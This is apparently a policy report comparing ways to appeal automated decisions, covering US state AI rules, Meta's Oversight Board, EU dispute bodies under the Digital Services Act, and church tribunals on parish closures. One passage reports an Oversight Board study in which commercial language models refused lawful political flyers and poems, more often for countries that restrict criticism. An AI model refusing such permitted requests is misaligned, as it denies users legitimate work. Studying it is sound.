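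A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general's office held a hearing on the 26th. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects to much of the revision. It wants at least 12 months after publication before anyone has to comply. It also opposes requirements to name every source of personal data and disclose final scores, which it says could let people work out how a model operates.

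The Chamber's most interesting objection is to the test for material influence. Under the revised draft, the attorney general would presume that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the software's output and the decision matched it. The Chamber replies that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, so a match doesn't show that the software influenced the decision.

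That is a fair point about any single case, but the deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The deployer has the files to prove this, while Maya can't know what the reviewer read. The Amsterdam judges put the burden on Uber for the same reason.

Consumer groups think the draft rules are too weak. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, asked the attorney general in July to close loopholes in the act. Its lawyer Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility", as EPIC reported.

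Although the Chamber disagrees with EPIC about most things, it gives one reason to share EPIC's worry. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The Chamber complains that this promise isn't binding, but keeping it could hurt Maya. If the office pursues only the worst violations and nobody else can enforce the act, a landlord that carelessly ignores her request risks very little.

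Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, before legislators replaced it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case continues and that enforcement is suspended. It isn't clear how the suspension would affect the new act, since it arose from a challenge to the old one. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance date.

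### California: opting out, or an appeal instead

California's regulations on automated decisions apply from the same day but cover fewer systems. The technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, as the tech industry group CCIA points out in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026). The regulations implement the state's consumer privacy law, which covers larger businesses and data traders but not public bodies.

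A business that uses such technology for a significant decision must tell people in advance, explain the result on request, and usually let them opt out. Opting out lets people block the software's use on them without having to prove that it is wrong. But a business can generally refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably offer the appeal, because they can then keep using the software on everyone.

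The business must also assess whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits of using the software. Consumers have no right to appeal against its conclusion or to sue to enforce these rules.

A separate California bill, SB 947, as introduced in 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a person to check the system's output independently. This would protect workers before they lose their jobs, but it wouldn't give them a say in whether their employer uses the system.

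The table compares the main route under each law.

| Feature | EU: complaint under Article 85 | Colorado: human review | California: opt-out or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | Any person or organisation | The person who received the adverse decision | The consumer concerned |
| To whom? | A national authority or the AI Office | The deployer | The business using the technology |
| On what grounds? | A breach of the AI Act | False data, or any other reason to reconsider | None needed to opt out; an error in the decision for an appeal |
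| On what record? | The complainant's evidence, plus documents the authority can demand | The deployer's disclosure and the evidence in its files | The business's notice and explanation |
| What happens meanwhile? | The system keeps running unless the authority acts | The decision stands | The decision stands during an appeal |
| With what remedy? | The authority may order correction, withdrawal or recall | The deployer may change that person's result | The business stops using the technology on that person, or may change her result |

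## What can Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's platform dispute bodies change?

The human reviewer in a California appeal may be an employee of the business. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also handles most appeals itself, but it pays for an outside body, the Oversight Board, and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. Social media users in the European Union can also take disputes to independent bodies, but platforms don't have to follow their decisions. Neither route lets a user make a platform stop using an automated system.

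Léa, a hypothetical photographer in Lyon, sells prints through Instagram. Meta's software removes one of her pictures because it mistakes a marble statue for a naked person. A month later it disables her account. She can appeal to the Oversight Board about the picture, but not about the account.

### How an appeal reaches the Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal had damaged public trust in the company. According to Dawn, the Board began work in 2020, and its members included academics, media veterans and civil society figures. It now has 20 members.

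According to the Oversight Board's website, Léa must exhaust Meta's own appeals before she can ask the Board to take her case. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. The Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. A mistake about one statue would probably not qualify unless the software was making the same mistake with many other users.

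Her chances are poor anyway. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* reports 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

If the Board chose her case, a five-member panel would examine whether Meta had followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments, and a majority of the full Board would have to approve the panel's decision. The Board could order Meta to restore the picture, which makes this a form of merits review. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. It has also promised to apply such rulings to identical posts in the same context where technically feasible.

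Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind about a post after learning that the Board has selected it, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page. These reversals suggest that Meta's earlier reviews were often careless, but they don't show how many of the other half a million appeals deserved to succeed, because the Board doesn't pick cases at random.

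Along with a ruling, the Board can recommend changes to Meta's rules or how it enforces them. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it doesn't have to follow them.

### The cartoon that software kept removing

A case from Colombia shows how a dispute about one post can turn into a review of an automated system. In September 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone with batons, and sixteen months later Meta's software removed it. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and the software removes posts that match them. The cartoon had been added to one of these banks by mistake, so the software treated every copy as a violation.

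About 215 users appealed against the removal of the cartoon, and 98 per cent of them won, but Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case. As with Robodebt, each successful appeal fixed one person's problem while the software kept making the same error.

The Board ruled in September 2022 that Meta was wrong to remove the cartoon. It also recommended that Meta recheck any banked image that attracts many appeals with a high success rate, and that it publish error rates for the banks. Under the first recommendation, successful appeals would have led Meta to correct the system as well as restore the posts. But only the ruling on the cartoon was binding.

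### How much of the advice Meta follows

Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). According to the Board's own breakdown of 317 recommendations, from August 2025, Meta had carried out, was working on or said it was already doing 74 per cent of them.

That figure is generous, because published evidence confirmed that Meta had fully carried out only 60 recommendations, or 19 per cent, and partly carried out another 47. Meta declined 46 and left out or reframed 26.

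Meta can also close a recommendation without showing that it met the Board's test. The Board had asked Meta to make sure that its Content Library, a research tool, was a suitable replacement for CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to follow what spread on Facebook. Meta would pass the test if at least 75 per cent of users surveyed said they could continue their research. In the appendix to its report, Meta lists new features, calls the recommendation partly implemented and marks the work "complete", but gives no survey result.

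Still, a recommendation that Meta accepts can help far more people than a ruling. Since early 2025, Meta has followed a Board recommendation to let users who break certain rules for the first time avoid a strike, a mark that counts towards later penalties, by completing a short educational exercise. In three months nearly 3 million people started the exercise and more than 80 per cent finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a strike. If one of Léa's strikes had been for a first offence of this kind, the recommendation could have done more for her than an appeal.

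Meta doesn't have to consult the Board before it changes how moderation works. In January 2025 it replaced its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users. The Board said in April that Meta had acted "hastily". That November the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on extending the notes to other countries.

### The dispute over independence

Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already paid in. It added $30 million in 2024 to cover the Board's work through 2027. The Board has since received more money to continue through 2028, according to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026).

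Under the founding charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other early members jointly with them. Meta also appointed the original trustees. For later vacancies, a committee of the Board chooses candidates and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case.

These arrangements protect members fairly well when they rule on a post. The Board regularly overrules Meta and also criticises the company outside its cases. In October 2026, its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, and about Brazil's elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

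Meta has more influence over the Board's future and the limits of its authority. It decides every few years whether to renew the Board's funding, and nobody can amend the charter without its agreement. The Board's co-chairs have also become managers of the company that runs it, which gives them more say over the budget but makes them responsible for keeping the Board funded. These arrangements give the Board a reason to avoid demanding powers that Meta would find intolerable, though they don't prove that Meta influences rulings.

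Some critics care more about those missing powers than about who pays. Jan Penfrat of EDRi, a network of campaign groups, told reporters in December 2025 that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Board began. He said effective oversight would need to be bigger and faster, with "the power to actually make systemic changes". In its five-year review, the Board admitted to "frustrations" and to times when it did not have the impact it had hoped for.

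### Disabled accounts

Losing an account can hurt more than losing a post. Léa would lose her customers as well as her pictures. Yet the Oversight Board did not issue its first decision on a permanently disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), until 4 June 2026.

The account had more than 70,000 followers, and its owner had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on those posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta disables accounts in general. Meta's public rules were inconsistent, setting a 30-day restriction at five strikes on one page and ten on another. On Instagram, the only restriction before a permanent ban was a block on live broadcasting, which users with 1,000 followers or fewer couldn't do anyway, so they could go from warnings to losing their accounts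 with no effective penalty in between.

More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many were users who said they had lost accounts for no reason they could understand, and many thought software had made the decision and then rejected the appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported the same complaint, that people contesting a mistaken ban often dealt only with more AI.

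The Board couldn't take up their cases because its charter doesn't let users appeal to it about their accounts. Meta had referred the June case itself as a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations. It instead offered principles for the industry, such as telling people what part automation played in a ban, letting them explain an appeal in writing and prioritizing human review in borderline cases. It expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

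The next case, which the Board announced on 2 December, also came from Meta. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. A human reviewer had judged the picture, and the account's owner never appealed.

As long as Meta chooses the account cases, the Board may see mostly bans that are easy to defend. It can still use such a case to examine the whole penalty system, as it did in June. But it hasn't yet heard a case like Léa's, where the complaint is that the software got it wrong.

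### Europe's right to an outside review

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives Léa a second route. Under Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, after they remove or restrict a post or suspend an account. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

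Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. The body must be independent of the platforms and should normally decide within 90 days. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding result. Léa can still go to court afterwards.

Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator certified, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. It takes every dispute that falls within its scope and includes enough information, whereas the Board chooses the cases it finds interesting. Its staff ask whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights, so a user can't win by showing that the policy itself is bad.

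Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* for that year. It made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
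|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a reported post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59 per cent mostly reflects posts that platforms left up, and about half of all the decisions in which the Centre saw the content were about reported hate speech. The figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, just as a tribunal's reversal rate is not an error rate for a benefits agency. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025), covering November 2024 to August 2025, counted every kind of decision together and found that more than three-quarters went against the platform.

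### Winning by default

The Centre asks the platform to send the disputed content. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour without examining the merits. If the post is still online, the Centre can instead follow the user's link and judge the post. Without a default rule, a platform could block any appeal by not replying.

In the year to March 2026 the Centre made 7,378 default decisions, 72 per cent of the total. Counting those, users won 88 of every 100 decisions, but someone had looked at the content and agreed with the user in only 17 of those 88.

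Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible account disputes involving its platforms. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has given all the details the platforms had agreed were needed. Sometimes they send only the text of the user's profile. Some platforms argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the Centre says is wrong. YouTube argues that the DSA doesn't cover comments at all.

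The platforms' concern about repeated violations is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but Meta may disable an account because of strikes collected over a year, so the last post may look trivial by itself. Platforms should then send the earlier posts as well, because without them nobody outside the company can judge whether the ban was fair.

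In an ordinary civil court, someone who wins by default can usually enforce the judgment. Léa would get a decision in her favour, but Instagram could ignore it, and her account would stay closed in the meantime. She also wouldn't learn whether the ban was a mistake. The Centre says it hears every week from frustrated users in this position.

Platforms sometimes comply. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account over a post that wasn't hate speech, and later told the Centre it had carried out the Centre's decision on the account. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026. But platforms don't consistently report what they do after a ruling, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. In 2026, platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the European Commission have been discussing best practices that might fix this.

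Europe's system gives many more people a hearing than the Oversight Board does, but its decisions are weaker. The Centre is the better option for Léa's picture, because the Board could force Meta to restore it but would almost certainly never review the case. She can also get a ruling from the Centre on her account, though probably by default.

Some people's cases fall outside the remit of both the Oversight Board and Appeals Centre Europe. Many who wrote to the Board said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content, and others said strangers had hacked and used their accounts. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. Such users in the EU would have to find another certified body that does, or go to court.

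### Using many disputes to challenge a system

The Centre rules on one dispute at a time, and its decisions do not include general observations about policy. Campaign groups have worked around this by filing disputes in bulk and using the results as evidence.

The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants, Muslims, Jews and others. Most were in Slovak and had either got past the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. Where the Centre saw the content, it overruled the platform in 84 per cent of digiQ's disputes. Groups from Poland and Belgium won 64 and 67 per cent of theirs. These groups chose which posts to contest, so the figures don't measure how much hate speech the filters miss overall, but regulators can use them to decide where to look, such as in a language with few speakers.

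Regulators have a reason to care about this because the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning serious harms that their services may cause across society. Article 35 lists adjusting their moderation as one way to do so. In March 2026 the Commission and the national regulators invited the Centre to contribute to a report on these risks, and it sent examples from the three groups. If the Commission finds that a platform has failed to deal with the risk, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

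This comes closer to an appeal against a deployment than anything Léa can do alone. But it depends on the Commission taking up the matter, and it has done little for the people in the posts. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in these groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out, and most of the posts are still online.

### Could an oversight board cover AI developers?

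The Oversight Board is trying to extend its work beyond Meta. In July 2026 it published its first study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (Constantin, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, 2026).

The researchers asked each model for protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. They sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so no local law prohibited the material. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit criticism of the government and 34 per cent about countries that restrict it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited Thai law. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, refusal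 rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

The Board used a small number of prompts and couldn't tell whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. It doesn't treat the results as conclusive about any particular model, but they do show why individual appeals would struggle with this kind of harm. A student in Brisbane whose chatbot won't write a flyer about Saudi Arabia can't know whether the refusal reflects bias, since the models also refused one in seven requests about freer countries. Someone who sent 100 requests of each kind would expect 14 refusals for the freer countries and 34 for the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

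Even if she won, there would be no post to restore. The developer could give her the flyer and change nothing for the next student, who might get a different answer anyway because the model had been updated. A lasting remedy would mean adjusting the model or the instructions it is given, and the Board can only recommend that kind of change to Meta. If she was using another company's product built on the model, she might not know which company had caused the refusal.

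The existing approach would better suit other disputes, such as those over an AI company's decision to ban a customer. That decision is much like Meta's decision to disable an account, and an outside panel could look at the messages and the rule and decide whether the ban was fair. The panel would be less useful to someone whom a chatbot had defamed in a stranger's private conversation, because she might never find out.

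An outside body needs a law or the company's consent to hear appeals against the company's decisions. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act generally doesn't help people harmed by a chatbot, because it covers platforms that publish users' content, and a chatbot's answer to one person isn't published. Meta has agreed to be bound by the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, including AI-generated ones. In the recent case *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board told Meta to remove a deepfake. But Meta's consent covers what appears on its platforms, not how it trains or releases its models. Internal safety bodies don't replace an appeal. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its directors the power to delay a model's release, but gave people harmed by a model no right to bring a case to the committee.

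For now, the Board mostly offers AI companies advice. It wants them to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a model refuses a request because of a law or company policy. The Board's *An Export We Don't Want* also calls for "continuous assessment and oversight from independent experts". Regular testing would suit language models better than waiting for complaints, although testers could use complaints to decide what to look for.

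Meta's own moderation is an early trial of this approach. In March 2026 the company announced plans to use advanced AI models to enforce its rules. The Board welcomed the possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in less common languages. It also warned that the models could be biased, invent facts, and struggle with sarcasm and coded language. It asked for independent oversight during the change and for data on how well the system performs.

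The Board now has early, confidential access to the system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, the Board asked the public for evidence on appeals, human review and ways to audit such systems. It will use the answers in a report for the whole industry, so its principles aren't finished yet.

Early access lets the Board look for faults before thousands of people lose their accounts, which no appeal can do. Confidentiality may be necessary to get this access, but it prevents Léa from citing what the Board has seen when she contests her own ban. If the Board concluded that the system wasn't ready, it could advise Meta to wait, but Meta could deploy it anyway.

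## How do church tribunals hear appeals against decisions that affect a whole community?

Like Meta, the Catholic Church reviews its own leaders' decisions, but the Church's reviewers can overrule a decision that affects a whole community. When a bishop closes a parish (a local Catholic community that usually has its own church and priest), the parishioners can appeal to the Vatican, which sometimes orders him to keep it open.

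A closure resembles a deployment decision because the bishop makes a single choice that affects everyone in the parish, without judging any one person's claim. The canon lawyers and judges who explain the Church's rules don't discuss AI, so each comparison with software is an inference from their work.

### From the parish to Rome

The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* sets out the procedure, called *hierarchical recourse*, in canons 1732 to 1739. It applies when a bishop issues a *decree*, a written decision about a particular person or case. A parishioner must first ask him in writing to withdraw or amend the decree, within ten "useful" days of receiving official notice. If he refuses, or does not answer within thirty days, she has fifteen useful days to appeal to his superior, which for a parish closure is the Dicastery for the Clergy, the Vatican department responsible for priests and parishes.

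American dioceses usually explain "useful days" as working days, as the Diocese of St. Cloud's *Decree Appeal Process* does. The legal meaning is more generous, because according to *La disciplina canonica dei ricorsi gerarchici* (Labanca, 2026), days don't count toward the deadline while someone is unaware of her right or unable to act, though she has to prove this.

After the dicastery, parishioners can appeal to the Apostolic Signatura, the Church's highest court. Parishioners of Holy Trinity, a Boston parish for German Catholics, went through every stage, and the Apostolic Signatura (2009) recorded the dates.

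| Step | Time limit | Holy Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Parishioners ask the bishop to withdraw the decree | 10 useful days | They learned of it on 30 June 2008 and wrote on 7 July |
| The bishop answers | 30 days | He refused on 1 August |
| Parishioners appeal to the Vatican department | 15 useful days | 15 August |
| The department decides | 3 months, which it can extend | It refused on 2 January 2009 |
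| Parishioners appeal to the Signatura | 60 useful days | 8 February |
| The Signatura decides | None in these canons | It refused on 13 November |

The decree took effect on the day these parishioners heard about it. Asking a bishop to withdraw a decree also counts as asking him to suspend it, and in this case he suspended it. If a bishop doesn't suspend a decree within ten days, his superior may, but only for grave reasons.

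Some decrees are suspended automatically on appeal. Labanca's list of these includes removing a parish priest and expelling a member of a religious order, but not closing a parish. Church law therefore gives a priest appealing his removal more protection than parishioners appealing the closure of their parish. In practice, Rome often intervenes. In 2025 it suspended the mergers of 14 parishes in Buffalo, New York, while it considered their appeals (Catholic News Agency, 2025). That summer a parishioner, Victoria Vanill, got another Buffalo closure suspended by filing her own appeal, according to *Parishioners continue to fight against Diocese of Buffalo to keep churches open*.

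The dicastery offers merits review. Parishioners may appeal "for any just reason", so they can argue that a closure is unwise, not only that it is unlawful. The dicastery can cancel, amend or replace the decree, and Labanca writes that it can do anything the bishop could have done. But it usually works from the file that the diocese compiled for the original decree, which limits how much parishioners can show it.

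The Signatura reviews only whether the authorities broke the law, either in how they reached a decision or in what they decided (Martens 2017, *Hierarchical recourse as a dialogue between particular church and universal Church*). The second ground rarely helps a parish. *Several Competences, but One Sole Dicastery* (2018), a lecture on the court, describes bishops' discretion over parishes as so broad that a breach is extremely difficult to prove. The lecture also argues that the court's existence helps, because Vatican departments examine appeals more carefully when the losing side can take the case to a judge.

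### How Boston's parishioners lost

In 2004 the Archdiocese of Boston dissolved 70 parishes, according to The Boston Pilot's *Vatican high court rejects final appeal of closed churches*. The archdiocese cited a shortage of priests, a lack of money and falling attendance. Parishioners from ten of the closed parishes appealed as far as the Signatura, the Vatican's high court.

The first ruling, in early 2008, went against a parish in Lowell that had served French-speaking immigrants. It quoted the archdiocese's advocate as saying that the Vatican had given Cardinal Seán O'Malley, the archbishop, "maximum discretion" to save the archdiocese "from monetary ruin", which the sexual abuse crisis had partly caused (Paulson, 2008, *Vatican Ruling Bad News for Parish-Closing Opponents*). O'Malley had repeatedly told Catholics that he wasn't closing parishes to pay abuse settlements, and his spokesman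 said there was no evidence that anyone would have said what the ruling quoted. The parishioners lost, but the ruling, which they had to have translated from Latin, gave them an explanation for the closures that they hadn't heard in Boston.

The judges refused more appeals in May 2010. They said that O'Malley had properly considered the whole archdiocese as well as the individual parish, according to Catholic News Service's *Apostolic Signature upholds right of bishops to close any parish*. Canon 515 lets a bishop create, close or alter parishes once he has heard the *presbyteral council*, a body of priests that advises him. John Beal, a professor of canon law, told the news service that this gave bishops "almost unfettered discretion" provided they consulted the council.

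On this reasoning, a well-attended and financially sound parish could still lose its appeal, because the court accepted the needs of the archdiocese as a sufficient reason. A city could defend its fraud software in the same way. It could concede that one in four of the payments the software stops belongs to an honest claimant, but argue that the savings help the city as a whole. Reviewers who accept that argument will seldom rule for the people harmed.

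In the Holy Trinity decree, the judges held that Catholics have a right to pastoral care but not to any particular parish. The parishioners were therefore entitled to appeal even though they had no right to the outcome they sought.

By February 2008, Catholic protesters in Boston had occupied five closed churches for up to 40 months, and the archdiocese said it was spending $880,000 a year to maintain the contested parishes. The 2010 rulings left the parishes with no further recourse inside the Church, according to The Catholic Post's *Process on closed Boston parishes ends, protests continue* (2010). Two groups of parishioners later also lost separate appeals over the church buildings.

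### Appeals that succeeded

An archbishop can lose an appeal if he consulted his priests too late. The Apostolic Signatura's *Sentencia del Supremo Tribunal de la Signatura Apostólica* (2015) is a judgment from November 2012 on an archbishop's decree merging an unnamed parish into its neighbour. The priest in charge of the parish appealed, arguing first that the decree gave no reasons. This argument failed because a Vatican department had supplied the missing reasons when it upheld the decree.

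His second argument won the case. The archbishop had already made up his mind when he met the presbyteral council. The evidence was a letter announcing the closure, to be read aloud to the parish, and his statements at the council meeting that the decision was already taken and unavoidable. A bishop doesn't have to follow the council's advice, but he has to listen to it while it can still change his mind. The judges found a breach of procedure but no breach in the substance of the decision.

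They relied on two older judgments. In one, from a 1992 case, the court let two parishioners challenge the Archbishop of Chicago's decision to close their church, according to *The Right of Defence in the Administrative Process of the Removal* (Kovoorputhenpurayil, 2016). The court found that the archbishop, too, had decided before the council gave its opinion.

Parishioners of Holy Rosary, in Newfoundland, won twice before the Vatican department. Three months after the first ruling, Archbishop Peter Hundt issued a second decree merging the parish, which the department rejected in June 2025. The Pillar's *Vatican overrules Canadian bishop's decision to close parish, again* quotes parishioner Ed Martin as saying that the second decree gave no just cause based on the present state of the parish.

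In 2020 the Vatican department told bishops that a shortage of priests or the general finances of a diocese does not justify closing a parish, and that the reasons must concern the parish itself. This test is stricter than the one applied in Boston. It made merits review much more useful, because parishioners can now answer the bishop's case with facts they know, such as how many people come to Mass.

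The Diocese of Buffalo has since become a large test of the new approach. In 2024 Bishop Michael Fisher announced that he would merge about a third of the diocese's parishes. On 8 December 2025 the campaign group Save Our Buffalo Churches said on Facebook that the Vatican had revoked three closures since November (Payne, 2025, *Vatican reverses several parish closures in Diocese of Buffalo, advocates say*). Two more parishes won their appeals in August 2026. Fisher accepted those rulings, though his spokesman said the diocese would watch closely whether the parishes could support themselves (Payne, 2026, *Vaticano salva duas paróquias da extinção em diocese americana*).

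One of the successful parishes, Holy Apostles, also won an appeal against the diocese's demand for $1.3 million towards a settlement with abuse survivors. The demand was for 80 per cent of the parish's unrestricted cash and assets, the rate for parishes due to close or merge. The Vatican revoked it because the bishop hadn't followed the required procedure, and ordered the diocese to return any money it had already taken, according to Post-Journal's *Holy Apostles Parish appeal of sex abuse assessment upheld* (2026).

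Other parishes lost their appeals. In July 2025, the Vatican upheld the merger of St. Michael, in the city of Buffalo, and the man who had appealed said he would take the case further (Diocese of Buffalo, *The Dicastery for Clergy Rules on St. Michael Recourse*, 2025). In December 2026, more than two years after the original decree, the bishop ordered the parish to merge by the 27th (Buckley, *Bishop orders St. Michael's to merge with St. Louis Church*, 2026).

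Winning an appeal does not always settle the matter, because a bishop can correct the fault and issue a new decree, much as Arkansas officials tried to bring back their care formula after losing in court. When the Vatican ruled against closing three Massachusetts churches in 2011, it left open the possibility of a new decree that followed the proper procedure, Catholic News Agency reported. In August 2026 Fisher issued a new decree merging St. Jude, a parish near Niagara Falls that had already faced closure once (Buckley, 2026, *St. Jude Catholic Church in North Tonawanda set to close and merge*).

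### Who counts as aggrieved?

Anyone who claims that a decree has aggrieved her may appeal. Labanca reads this as requiring an interest that others can recognise, so hurt feelings are not enough. Someone who merely thinks a closure is a mistake may write to the bishop but has no standing. An appellant doesn't have to prove her loss in advance, or even be baptised.

In 1987 a Vatican commission ruled that a group of Catholics without legal recognition in the Church can't appeal as a group, but that its members can appeal, alone or together, if they have actually suffered harm. A campaign such as Save Our Buffalo Churches can therefore organise appeals, but named parishioners have to sign them. This is a much smaller obstacle than some secular standing tests, since one parishioner's appeal can suspend a closure for everybody.

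The parish is a legal person in church law, separate from the diocese. But the priest represents it, and he answers to the bishop who wants to close it. The priest in the 2012 case appealed anyway. Parishioners can't count on that, so it matters that they can appeal without him.

Parishioners also need a decision to appeal against. Hierarchical recourse doesn't cover general rules or plans, so Buffalo's parishioners had to contest the decree on each parish rather than the whole plan. Sometimes a bishop issues no decree. In Minnesota, parishioners of Sts. Peter and Paul say that their bishop agreed to keep the parish open and then effectively closed it. They are taking the dispute to the Vatican, according to Catholic World Report's *In Minnesota, a dispute over a rural parish heads to the Vatican* (2026).

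Canon law partly addresses this kind of evasion by treating silence as a refusal. A parishioner can appeal if her bishop ignores her request for thirty days, and she can go on to the Signatura if a Vatican department misses its deadline.

### Permission first in the Church of England

All these appeals begin after the bishop has decided. In the Church of England, by contrast, a parish that wants to change its church building needs permission before it starts work. (Closing a church follows a separate procedure.) The permission, called a *faculty*, comes from the diocese's *consistory court*. The bishop appoints the court's judge, a lawyer called the chancellor, but the chancellor decides independently.

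Suppose a parish wants to replace its Victorian pews with chairs. It asks a committee of experts for advice, applies to the court, and puts up a notice describing the plan for 28 days. Anyone who lives in the parish or is on the church's electoral roll may object, whether or not the change would harm them. The local council and national heritage bodies may also object, and the chancellor can admit other people with enough interest in the case. Objectors can send a letter for the chancellor to consider or become full parties, which lets them give evidence and question the parish's witnesses.

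If the building is listed for its architectural or historic interest, the chancellor works through a series of questions from *Re St Alkmund, Duffield* (2012), a case about moving a chancel screen in Derbyshire. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Would the proposal harm the significance of the church as a building of special interest?
2. If not, has the parish overcome the ordinary presumption in favour of leaving things as they are?
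3. If it would cause harm, how serious is the harm?
4. How clear and convincing is the justification for the proposal?
5. Would the public benefit outweigh the harm, given the strong presumption against harmful changes?

The more serious the harm, the greater the benefit must be, and a chancellor should allow serious harm to the most important buildings only in exceptional cases. The parish has to justify what it wants to do, so an objector doesn't have to show that the parish broke a law or acted irrationally.

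In 2022, a church court refused to let Jesus College, Cambridge, move a large marble memorial out of its chapel. The college wanted to move it because the man it honoured, Tobias Rustat, had invested in the slave trade. Former students were among those who objected to the move. The deputy chancellor, David Hodge, found that it would do considerable harm to the chapel and that the college's justification wasn't clear and convincing, partly because many people wrongly believed that Rustat's gifts to the college had come from slavery. The ruling went against students who said that they couldn't worship comfortably beneath the memorial.

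Church courts have also ruled on technology. When a parish in Chingford, in north-east London, wanted to host mobile phone equipment, the chancellor refused because people could use the network to view pornography. An appeal court reversed his decision in 2007, but he had been able to consider how the equipment could affect strangers before anyone switched it on.

### What could carry over to AI

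The ten-day limit would be useless to Ines if it ran from the date of the decision. Suppose her city decides in March to buy the fraud software, announces nothing, and first stops her payment in October. Her right to appeal would have expired months before she knew the software existed. The ten days should start when she receives notice, as they do in canon law. The short deadline would then give the city a reason to announce its decision promptly, because any claimant could still appeal until it did.

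The notice should also say how to appeal. According to Labanca, canon law generally doesn't require this, but the Archdiocese of Philadelphia's *Recourse Against Administrative Decrees* gives parishioners the deadlines and the addresses in Philadelphia, Washington and Rome. The rule on silence is also worth borrowing. If Ines asked the city to stop using the software and heard nothing for thirty days, the law could treat that as a decision to refuse, which she could then challenge.

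The duty to consult is useful only if someone can enforce its timing. Martens writes that the presbyteral council must advise the bishop, not rubber-stamp a decision he has already made. A reviewer could apply the same test to the assessments that the EU's AI Act will require before some deployments. If the city signed a non-cancellable contract in March and assessed the risks in May, or drafted the press release before it read the test results, the reviewer could set the deployment aside without deciding whether the software worked. But the council is made up of priests, not parishioners, and a city that consulted only its own benefits officers would repeat this, the rule's main weakness.

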